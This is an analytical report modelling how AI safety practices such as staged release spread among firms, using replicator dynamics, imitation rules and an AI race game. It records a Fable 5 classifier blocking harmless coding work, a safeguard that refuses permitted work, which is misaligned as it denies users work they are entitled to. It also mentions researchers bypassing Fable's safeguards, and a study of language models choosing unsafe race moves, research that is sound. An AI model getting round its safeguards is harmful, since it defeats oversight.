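OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model that it announced on 14 February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce disinformation or spam, so it first published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

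Rivals only partly copied staged release. The team behind Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, at first shared its largest version only with researchers who applied. But in August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published a replica of the full GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In September, Salesforce released a language model of about the same size without staging the release. Once comparable models were public, withholding GPT-2 could do much less to protect people.

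OpenAI staged the release of GPT-3 differently in 2020. It kept the model on its own servers and admitted users from a waiting list until November 2021. A year later, it opened ChatGPT to anyone with an account from the first day. Immediate release then became usual for leading chat models. Anthropic opened Claude 3 to customers in 159 countries at launch in March 2024, and OpenAI began giving GPT-5 to free users on launch day in August 2025.

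Staged release never quite disappeared. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora to selected testers in February 2024 and released it that December. Whether the practice lapsed therefore depends on which products the table covers. From 2023 to 2025, its share was close to zero among flagship chat models but higher among all AI products. In the replicator equation, a practice with zero share cannot spread, so a table limited to flagship models would have to record the 2026 revival as a new start.

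### The restricted previews of 2026

A firm can restrict a release in the same way by choice or under government pressure, but the two cases have different implications for copying. The table therefore needs a column for who initiated each restriction.

Anthropic initiated the restriction on access to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, it said it did not plan to release the model generally and needed better safeguards before it could offer such models widely. It gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than forty others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic was also talking to US officials about the model, but it presented the restriction as its own decision. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) likewise attributes the cautious approach to Anthropic and AWS.

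OpenAI did not immediately follow. According to Neowin, it opened its security-focused model to thousands of developers but limited a more specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to people defending critical infrastructure.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

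Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The suspension of both models was therefore the government's decision, although Anthropic had itself chosen to restrict Mythos 5 at launch. The suspension also belongs in the table as a recall, because Fable was already on general release. It happened even though the US government, the UK institute and private groups had all tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

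With GPT-5.6, the government made its request before the launch. OpenAI began releasing the model to partners on 26 June. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, put their number at 20. The general release followed on 9 July, after CAISI had done more tests and the Department of Commerce had approved it, according to *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no order compelled it. But the government had taken a rival's models offline two weeks earlier, so refusing would have looked risky. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was uncertainty about how people might misuse the model. The best code for this case is "government request, with the firm's agreement".

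OpenAI staged the release of its next major model as well, although it had objected to making such previews the default. On 3 September it gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days, and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Coverage of the launch mentions no government request. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the move to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, which makes this release the best candidate for a case of one firm copying another. OpenAI also had other reasons to stage the release. It had paused some development for two weeks that summer after models it was testing were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*.

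| Model | Restricted from | General access | Who initiated the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Never; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Never | Anthropic, then the government from 12 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | Government, by request |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned within days for paying users | OpenAI; no request found |
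| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | Unknown |

The restricted stage has become much shorter, falling from 264 days for GPT-2 to 13 for GPT-5.6. The public waited 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. A table should record these lengths, because a practice that delays release by two weeks can survive in a market where one that delays it by nine months would not.

Anthropic has also turned a temporary stage into a lasting division between users. The split between Mythos and Fable has continued into version 5.2, and in October the company introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. This causes less delay than holding back the whole model, but it has other drawbacks. To satisfy the government, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this classifier blocks harmless coding work more often.

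Three of the nine firms in the index (33%) restricted a flagship model in 2026. The count falls to two (22%) if it includes only restrictions that a firm demonstrably chose for itself.

### Why open weights are different

A firm can reverse a release if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the file of parameters needed to run it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers after receiving the government's order. When Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, somebody posted them online within about a week, and Meta could not recall the copies.

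Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe research in which fewer than 100 training examples undid techniques meant to make harmful knowledge inaccessible. They say open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer that restricts a closed model may therefore have only months before others can download a comparable one.

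Open-weight developers can still stage a release until they publish the weights. They can first offer the model through their own servers or, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, publish smaller versions. Each publication is permanent, but the firm can still withhold the next. The ethics committee's approval in DeepSeek's new policy is one point at which the firm can withhold a release. The table should record the publication date as the end of staging and give particular weight to tests done before it, because the firm cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

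### The record in late 2026

The entries below combine the cases above. Counts out of nine refer to the firms in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the counts for testing are from June.

| Practice | Firms | First date | Lapses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger tests by the firm | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | March 2023 (GPT-4) | No uplift trials reported for the newest models in the index | 5 of 9, with xAI's tests narrower |
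| Outside tests before release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | March 2023 (GPT-4) | Shorter access reported in 2025 | 4 of 9; firms control the terms |
| Independent review of the firm's tests | None found | None | None | 0 of 9; Illinois audits begin in 2028 |
| Staged release by choice | OpenAI, Anthropic | February 2019 (GPT-2) | Rare for flagship chat models, 2023–2025 | 2 of 9, with shorter stages or lasting tiers |
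| Staged release at government request | OpenAI | June 2026 (GPT-5.6) | Restriction ended 9 July | One clear case; Google's is unknown |

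## Choosing how a practice is assumed to spread

An adoption table shows that a practice's share changed, but not how. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, five months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos, it may have copied a rival that was doing well, or it may have worked out independently that a staged launch would be to its advantage. A practice can also gain market share without any firm changing its conduct, if the firms that follow it grow faster than the others. These processes can produce different adoption curves and end points, so a modeller has to specify which one the equation represents.

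### From a copying rule to the equation

Suppose each firm reviews its practice v times a year on average. At each review, it looks at one other firm, chosen at random. If that firm has a higher payoff, the reviewing firm copies its practice with probability k times the difference in payoffs. Otherwise, the reviewing firm changes nothing.

Non-adopters make up a share 1 − x of the industry, so they carry out v(1 − x) reviews a year for every firm in it. In a fraction x of those reviews, the non-adopter happens to look at an adopter. If adopters have the higher payoff, the non-adopter then switches with probability k(π₁ − π₀). Multiplying the three terms gives

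dx/dt = vk × x (1 − x) × (π₁ − π₀)

If adopters have the lower payoff, they switch instead, and the same formula holds with a negative gap. The formula is the two-option replicator equation with an extra factor, vk, which converts a difference in money or reputation into a rate per year. With more than two options, adding up the flows between every pair of options gives the general replicator equation.

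For example, suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, k is 1, and firms review the practice twice a year. A payoff gap of 0.25 then gives a rate of 0.5 a year. If five of twenty firms follow the practice, the other fifteen carry out thirty reviews a year. In about a quarter of these, or 7.5, the firm compares itself with an adopter, and it copies the practice in a quarter of those comparisons. The practice therefore gains about two firms in the first year.

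The rule also limits how fast a practice can spread, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so the rate can never be higher than the number of reviews a year. When seven firms published safety frameworks within fifteen days in February 2025, the odds of adoption rose 4.5-fold, which corresponds to a rate of about 37 a year. Copying alone could produce that rate only if each firm reviewed its policy every ten days and found the largest possible payoff gap each time. The rule therefore cannot plausibly explain the adoptions in those fifteen days, though it may explain others in the record.

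### Why the copying should be proportional

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, gave a reason for choosing this rule over others. He imagined people who remember nothing of earlier rounds and see only their own latest result and one other person's. He looked for rules that never lower the expected payoff, whatever the odds behind each option. He proved that under any such rule, people change only by imitating the person they observed, and the net chance of switching is proportional to the difference in results. He argued that the best of these rules is to copy only those who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

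Copying anyone who did better, even slightly, fails Schlag's test because firms that do so mistake luck for quality. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a firm that tests its models carefully always earns 50. A firm that skips the tests earns 60 nine times in ten and loses 100 the tenth time, for an average of 44. Skipping looks better in nine comparisons out of ten, so firms that copy any better result will mostly give up testing. Proportional copying weights each comparison by the payoff gap, so the nine small advantages count for 9 × 10 = 90 and the one large loss counts for 50 + 100 = 150, and testing spreads.

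This matters for danger tests, whose main benefit is to prevent rare and costly failures. Proportional copying favours these tests only if firms see the failures and respond to their full size. The rule also makes the derivation robust to noise. Some adopters will do worse than some non-adopters even when the practice is better on average, but the net flow still depends only on the difference in average payoff. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, likewise derives the equation for players who compare instantaneous payoffs instead of averages.

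Outsiders seldom know what a rival earned from a particular safety practice, so any comparison of payoffs is doubtful. *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (Björnerstedt and Weibull, 1996) studies rules that require less information. Under one of them, described in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* (Weibull, 1998), people reconsider more often when their own payoff is low and then copy someone at random. If adopters and non-adopters reconsidered at the same rate, switches in the two directions would cancel out. Because the worse-off group reconsiders more often, it loses members. If the rate of reconsidering falls linearly as the payoff rises, the result is again the replicator equation.

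A firm therefore needs to know only whether it is dissatisfied. Random meetings are harder to assume for AI companies. Schlag requires that any two individuals be equally likely to observe each other, but a small developer probably watches OpenAI more closely than OpenAI watches it.

### Copying the majority, copying the leader and best response

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation into two groups. In the first, firms follow others they believe are better informed, and in the second, they imitate to keep up with rivals. Neither motive requires a firm to compare payoffs, so both can lead to rules other than proportional copying.

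Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, modelled people who give some weight to what the majority does. In his model, the payoff gap gives way to an overall bias:

B = (1 − w) g + w (2x − 1)

Here w is the weight on conformity, between 0 and 1, and g is the practice's own appeal. The term 2x − 1 is negative while fewer than half follow the practice and positive afterwards. Setting B to zero gives a tipping point at

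x = 1/2 − g(1 − w)/(2w)

With g = 0.2 and w = 0.3, the tipping point is 27%, so a practice that five of twenty firms follow would die out, and one that six follow would take over. If the practice is appealing enough that g(1 − w) is greater than w, there is no tipping point and it spreads from any share above zero.

The formula also applies to practices that firms would rather avoid. With g = −0.2, the tipping point moves to 73%, so a costly safety practice that fifteen of twenty firms (75%) already follow would become universal. Under proportional copying, the same practice would decline from any share below 100%.

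Henrich uses conformity to explain why many innovations start slowly. Hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of a group of Iowa farmers and only six more to reach 99%. Safety frameworks do not fit this pattern well. The share of the twenty Seoul signatories with a framework passed 50% in February 2025, when conformity should have begun to favour adoption, but it has stayed at 60% since then. The eight remaining firms may be conforming to a different group. Among the nine leading Chinese developers, for instance, only DeepSeek has a framework.

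A practice can spread much faster when firms copy the leader than it would under the replicator equation. Suppose firms review their conduct once every two years on average and then do whatever the leading firm does. If only the leader has a practice at first, the share of firms with that practice goes from 5% to about 42% in a year. Under the replicator equation, with a constant rate of 0.5 a year, it would reach only 8%. But the practice can vanish just as quickly if the leader drops it, and its own payoff hardly affects whether it spreads. Henrich notes that people copy successful individuals even in things unrelated to their success, such as a basketball star's cologne. Similarly, a small AI developer might copy the format of a famous laboratory's system card even if the format had nothing to do with the laboratory's success.

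Under best response, a firm works out which option has the highest payoff, given what everyone does now, and adopts it. Sandholm (2007) points out in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that people who evaluate the options directly can choose one that nobody uses. Best response could therefore account for the first safety framework.

The next table compares the rules for a practice with a constant payoff gap. For majority copying, it assumes that conformity outweighs the gap.

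| Rule | Pays more, 1 firm in 20 has it | Pays less, 19 in 20 have it | Pays more, no firm has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | Spreads slowly at first | Declines slowly at first | Stays absent |
| Copying the majority | Dies out | Becomes universal | Stays absent |
| Copying the leader | Spreads if the leader has it | Declines if the leader lacks it | Stays absent until the leader starts |
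| Best response | Spreads quickly | Declines quickly | Appears and spreads |

Small differences between rules can matter even when every rule favours higher payoffs. In *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) simulated 1,000 agents choosing between two conventions, A and B. Two agents who meet earn 1 each if both use A, 2 each if both use B, and nothing otherwise. At the start, 30% of the agents used B.

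Under proportional copying, B spreads only if more than a third of the population already uses it. It started at 30%, so it died out. In another version with the same game and starting point, each agent that reconsidered tried both conventions once, against randomly chosen partners, and kept the one that earned more. B took over in that version because, at 30%, a trial of B succeeds often enough that about 40% of those who reconsider choose it.

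*Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that in certain games, even a tiny chance of using a second learning rule can lead a population to a different end state. An industry in which most firms copy their rivals and a few calculate for themselves could therefore behave differently from a model of either rule alone. A small number of firms adds a further complication, which modellers often handle with the Fermi rule. Under this rule, a firm sometimes copies a less successful rival by chance.

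### Market selection

In evolutionary economics, the same equation describes firms that do not change at all. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, treated a firm's routines as its relatively lasting traits. Profitable firms expand and their routines come to govern more of the industry's output. Metcalfe (1998), in *Evolutionary Economics and Creative Destruction*, put this process into replicator form. Let sᵢ be the market share of firm i, gᵢ the growth rate of its sales, and ḡ the average growth rate weighted by market share. Then

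dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)

This is arithmetic and holds for any set of firms. It becomes a theory when the modeller ties growth to some measure of fitness. In Metcalfe's models, that measure is typically unit cost. Firms with lower costs earn more, invest in more capacity and take market share from the others.

Grouping the firms by whether they follow a practice gives the two-option equation again. The share x is now the fraction of the market that adopters hold, and the payoff gap is the difference between the average growth rates of adopters and non-adopters. A practice can therefore spread or almost disappear in this sense even if no firm adopts or drops it.

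Market selection is slow unless growth rates differ a great deal. If adopters hold 25% of the market and grow two percentage points a year faster than the rest, they need about 55 years to reach 50%, or eleven years if they grow ten points faster. For comparison, twelve firms adopted a safety framework in seventeen months.

### Separating selection from adoption

An equation that George Price published in 1970 splits a change in weighted adoption into the part due to market selection and the part due to firms changing their conduct. Let pᵢ be 1 if firm i follows the practice and 0 if it does not, and let a prime mark the later date. Then

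change in adoption = Σ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ) pᵢ + Σ sᵢ′ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)

The first sum is the change due to shifting market shares, with each firm's conduct held fixed. The second is the change due to firms starting or stopping the practice, weighted by their new market shares.

Suppose three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, and only the largest publishes system cards. A year later their shares are 40%, 35% and 25%, and the smallest firm has also begun to publish system cards.

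| Firm | Share before | Share after | Practice before | Practice after | Selection | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 40% | Yes | Yes | −10 | 0 |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest | 20% | 25% | No | Yes | 0 | +25 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 50% | 65% | −10 | +25 |

Weighted adoption rises from 50% to 65%, entirely because another firm adopted system cards. The one firm that had them at the start lost a fifth of its market share, but someone who saw only the total might conclude that system cards help firms grow.

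The split depends partly on convention. Of the 25 points, 20 reflect the smallest firm's original size and 5 reflect its growth during the year. Some economists report those 5 separately. The split also needs a separate term for firms that enter or leave the market.

The equation doesn't show causes either. Harré (2025) applies it to AI governance in *From Firms to Computation* and stresses that it rests only on covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together. The largest firm may have lost customers because of its prices, in which case its system cards did not cause the −10. Harré uses the equation at several levels at once, separating competition between groups, such as firms or departments, from selection within them. That version could help analyze a company whose product teams differ in how carefully they release models.

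### Whether fitter firms grow faster

Market selection can spread a practice only if firms that perform better also grow faster. Economists have tested this mainly on manufacturing, and most have found a weak link. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) compared Italian and French firms and found large, lasting differences in productivity. More productive firms tended to be more profitable, but neither productivity nor profitability was strongly related to growth.

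Coad (2007), in *Testing the principle of 'growth of the fitter'*, found that profits had a positive effect on later growth in French manufacturing, but the effect was so small that he suggested treating the two as practically independent. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, found that productivity accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in firms' growth in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and that recent changes in productivity mattered more than its level.

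Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, found a similar pattern in US manufacturing, using a decomposition much like Price's to break down productivity growth between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within existing plants accounted for 48% of the growth. The movement of output towards plants that were already more productive contributed −8%, so on this measure selection slightly reduced growth. Another 34% came from plants that gained market share while improving, and 26% from new plants replacing those that closed. Selection therefore worked largely through closures and through plants that were themselves changing.

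These results may not carry over fully to AI, where customers can change supplier faster than a factory can add capacity. But the studies measured a firm's overall performance, and a model card or safety framework contributes very little to that, so its effect on growth should be even smaller than that of overall performance. Copying is therefore the better default assumption for documents. Market selection deserves more attention for practices that directly delay or restrict a product, such as a long staged release.

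### The objection that firms plan ahead

AI companies employ strategists, lawyers and lobbyists. A firm may publish a safety framework to influence a coming law, to attract researchers or because its founders care about safety for its own sake. A model of blind copying arguably leaves out most of what drives such a decision. Schlag's derivation does assume that individuals ignore how their choices affect what others will do later.

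The usual defense of replicator dynamics is that it only requires practices with higher payoffs to tend to spread, however firms make their decisions. Copying can also be deliberate. Posen and colleagues (2020) note in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* that the economist Armen Alchian, like Nelson and Winter, saw imitation as purposeful. On this view, firms assume that a successful rival has better practices and copy them to succeed too.

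Henrich adds some evidence that innovations spread by copying. In his basic model, people who judge an innovation independently, by its costs and benefits, adopt it fastest at the start. Yet most recorded adoption curves are S-shaped, as copying would predict, in cases ranging from insecticides among Colombian peasants to takeover defences among Fortune 500 companies. He concedes that other models of independent judgement can also produce S-shaped curves if people differ in certain ways.

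Weibull reports a general result that supports the reply. Suppose that all options are present at the start and that, whenever some option does better than average, at least one such option is growing. If the population then settles down, it settles in a state where nobody could gain by switching alone, whatever the other details of the copying rule.

The rule for how a practice spreads affects which of several resting points a population reaches, and how soon. In the simulations with conventions A and B, every rule favoured higher payoffs, yet the population ended at opposite extremes depending on the rule. Knowing only that firms favour higher payoffs is therefore enough to forecast that a practice with a constant advantage will spread, but not to forecast the year in which half the firms will have it, or which practice will win when there is a tipping point.

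The reply also fails when firms accept a loss now in order to change what others do. With the tipping point for system cards at 40%, a far-sighted firm might publish cards at a loss and persuade seven others to join it. The practice's share would then rise even though firms would earn more at the time by dropping it.

Weibull describes a game in which foresight and selection lead to different predictions. A newcomer decides whether to enter a monopolist's market, and the monopolist either yields or starts a price war that hurts both. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by yielding. A far-sighted newcomer therefore ignores the threat of a price war and enters. In a population that learns from results, newcomers may instead lose money and learn to stay out before the monopolists have learned to yield. The threat then persists because few newcomers enter.

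Promises to halt development could survive in a similar way. Eight of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared state conditions for halting, but the promise requires little of a firm until one of its models meets those conditions. Until then, payoffs barely select against the promise, so its long survival is poor evidence that firms would keep it under pressure.

Some founders keep a practice out of conviction. A modeller could count their satisfaction as part of the payoff, but then any practice that spread would by definition have had a high payoff, and no adoption record could contradict the model. It is better to measure payoffs independently of adoption and to treat committed firms separately. If two of twenty firms will keep a practice whatever its payoff, its share cannot fall below 10% unless one of them changes hands or fails. Other firms can also still copy them, so the practice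 can spread again if a new law or an accident makes it profitable.

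## Setting payoffs when speed wins

The replicator equation needs a payoff gap, whichever copying rule a modeller chooses. For danger tests and staged release, much of that gap comes from lost time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race and converts lost time into payoffs. Han's later summary outlined the model, including its low, intermediate and high levels of risk, but did not give the numbers.

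### One round of the race

Two firms race to dominate some field of AI. In each round of development, a firm either follows safety precautions (a careful firm) or skips them (a careless one). Both firms sell products and split each round's revenue in proportion to their speed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| b | Revenue the two firms split each round | 4 |
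| s | Speed of a careless firm, if a careful one has speed 1 | 1.5 |
| B | Prize for finishing first, shared in a tie | 10,000 |
| W | Rounds a careful firm needs to finish | 100 in a short race, 1,000,000 in a long one |
| p_r | Setback risk: the chance that a firm that is always careless loses everything | Varies |
| p_fo | Detection chance: the chance per round that outsiders catch a careless firm, which then earns nothing that round | Varies |

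The values are illustrative because Han and colleagues had little data on the real race. With no detection, a firm earns the following in one round, before any prize or setback.

| | Against a careful rival | Against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | b/2 − c = 1.0 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Careless firm | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2.0 |

Skipping precautions raises a firm's payoff by 1.4 whatever its rival does, so the payoff gap for taking precautions is −1.4 at every adoption share. If 90% of firms are careful at first, the ratio of careful firms to careless ones starts at 9. It falls to one ninth, with 10% of firms careful, after (ln 81)/1.4, or about 3.1, time units. Under the copying rule derived earlier, with vk at 0.5 a year, the fall takes a little over six years.

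Detection changes this result because a careful firm collects all of b when outsiders catch its rival. At a detection chance of 50%, a careful firm earns 1.8 on average against a careless rival, while two careless firms earn 1.5 each. But in an industry of careful firms, a careless one earns 1.2 and the others 1.0. These gaps of +0.3 and −0.2 match the earlier example of a lasting mixture, so the adoption share again settles at 60%. Careless firms earn more against any rival if the detection chance is below about 43%, and careful firms do if it is above about 58%.

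### Adding the prize and the setback

In a short race, the prize is much larger than the revenue from each round. Spread over 100 rounds, it is worth 100 a round. Two careful firms tie, so each averages 50 a round from the prize plus 1.0 from sales. A careless firm facing a careful one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, so it averages 150 a round from the prize plus 2.4 from sales. The modeller multiplies that total by the careless firm's chance of avoiding a setback. The careful firm gets only 0.6 a round from sales.

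| Setback risk | Both careful | Careful firm, careless rival | Careless firm, careful rival | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 0.6 | 122 | 62 |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61 | 31 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15 | 8 |

Two thresholds follow from these payoffs. To find the lower one, compare an industry in which everyone is careful with one in which nobody is. Firms share the prize equally in both, but careless firms reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p_r. Ignoring the small payoffs from sales, the careful industry earns more if 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means

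p_r > 1 − 1/s = 0.33

The upper threshold comes from an industry that is evenly split. Half the time, a careful firm meets another careful firm and gets half the prize, and otherwise it gets nothing, so it averages a quarter of the prize. A careless firm gets the whole prize half the time and half of it otherwise, so it averages three quarters and gets there s times as fast. The careful firm does better if 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

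p_r > 1 − 1/(3s) = 0.78

Han and colleagues divide setback risk into three zones. Below 33%, in the innovation zone, skipping precautions spreads and is more profitable for the industry as a whole. Above 78%, in the compliance zone, taking precautions spreads and is more profitable. In the dilemma zone between them, the industry would earn more if every firm took precautions, but skipping them spreads. At a risk of 60%, for example, an industry of careful firms earns 51 a round and an industry of careless ones earns 31. But the first firm to become careless earns 61, so others copy it. Once every firm is careless, one that returns to precautions earns 0.6 while its rivals earn 31, so no other firm copies it.

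These payoffs leave out harm to outsiders, so what is best for the industry in the innovation zone may still be bad for everyone else.

In the replicator equation, safe conduct can still need a minimum share of firms before it spreads, even when the risk is above the upper threshold. Once the risk exceeds about two thirds, an industry of careful firms is stable, because a single careless firm earns less than the rest. However, an industry of careless firms is also stable at almost any risk. The tipping point, the share of careful firms above which safe conduct spreads, is 81% when the risk is 70%, about half when it is 78%, and 17% when it is 90%. Han and colleagues use the halfway mark because they simulate 100 firms that copy with some error and occasionally try something new. In such a population, the option that does better at an even split is the more likely to take over from a single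 firm. Under the replicator equation, three careful firms out of twenty would give up their precautions even at a risk of 90%, and it would take a fourth for the other firms to become careful too.

The size of the speed advantage matters less than one might expect. A firm that saves two weeks on a ten-month project is only about 5% faster, but the thresholds are then 5% and 68%, so the dilemma zone is even wider than before. This is because a firm that finishes slightly ahead still takes the whole prize. Having more competitors makes things worse. For N firms racing at once, the upper threshold becomes

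1 − 1/(s N H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

The upper threshold is 0.94 with five firms and would be 0.99 with twenty, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless firm, which then wins. The lower threshold doesn't change with the number of firms.

### When the prize is distant

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and the payoffs from sales determine the outcome. With no detection, careful firms are better off as a group when the setback risk exceeds 50%. When firms are evenly split between always being careful and always being careless, the careful ones do better if the risk exceeds 64%. Detection matters much more than in a short race, where a careless firm that is caught loses one round's sales but keeps the prize.

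The length of the race also determines whether conditional strategies help. A conditionally careful firm takes precautions in the first round, then copies its rival's previous move. Such reciprocity protects cooperation in many repeated games because cheats gain only once. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reports that it does not improve safety in a short race. The careless rival gets ahead in the first round and the conditional firm never catches up, so the rival wins the prize.

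In a long race, losing the first round hardly matters. Han and colleagues calculate that conditional carefulness then beats carelessness at any setback risk above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, firms would therefore stay careful even though they would earn more as a group by being careless, and the 2019 paper concludes that regulators should promote risk-taking there. This result depends on an inconsistency. The paper assumes that setback risk grows with the share of careless rounds, but its payoff matrix includes no such risk for the many rounds in which a conditional firm copies a careless rival. If the same rule applies to conditional firms, their threshold rises to 50%. That is still below the 64% that always-careful firms needed, so reciprocity helps, but the range in which the paper recommends promoting risk-taking disappears.

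Real AI firms have features of both races. They earn revenue from every model they release, as in the long race, but a firm that expects a decisive breakthrough within a few years has the incentives of the short race.

### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. Participants acted as technology companies, each paired with a competitor. In every round, both chose between a safe option that advanced them one step and an unsafe one that advanced them 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were again 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0. Once five rounds had been played, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it should last nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

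A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the earnings from each round. The main regressions included 338 of the 471 people recruited and covered 2,888 decisions in 172 pairs.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the average participant chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers also predicted that appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would affect play, and found no sign that it did. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which they added later, played unsafely 64% of the time. This difference is significant in a simple comparison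 of participants, but not in regressions that allow for the two players in a pair influencing each other.

The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that participants responded to their rival's last move. Their odds of playing unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Participants who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafely later. Both patterns fit reciprocity better than copying of success, since the best predictor was the rival's move, not its payoff.

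Even the effect of the rival's last move is uncertain. In the regression that the researchers planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is less than half as large as in the most complete of the later regressions and falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

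The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, each extra step of lead cut the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, but only after rounds in which both players had played safely, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant when the regression leaves out the participant's opening move. When only the participant had played unsafely in the previous round, being further ahead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe play. The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition itself made people less careful.

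To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after opening safely or unsafely. Always playing safely is never an equilibrium in their model, because a player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead and wins with almost no risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to open safely and then copy. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy stays half a step behind and so avoids the setback, which the loser never faces. The equilibrium depends on that rule, but a real company can have an accident without being in the lead.

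If players nearly always copy whoever earned more, the simulation predicts unsafe play of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels, but the rates among people were 64%, 56% and 56%. The simulation fits best when payoffs matter little and players often switch at random. With that setting, a player who compares earnings with someone 50 units richer copies them 62% of the time, versus 50% if the choice were random. When the race model is applied to firms, we should therefore expect behaviour to change much less sharply at the thresholds than the algebra implies.

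### Language models in the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
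| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded to different things. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano played safely at every risk level. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% unsafe play at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average. However, the rival's last move, which best predicted what people did, hardly helped to predict that model's moves.

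The race model implies that safety should decline as more firms join. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so between 84% and 87% of the time. These figures are a poor test of the prediction because the payoffs changed with the number of players and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

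Small changes in the instructions could matter more than the payoffs. Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven may have understood more, but simulated players whose choices depend this much on wording can't replace data on how firms weigh speed against safety.

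### Who bears the setback

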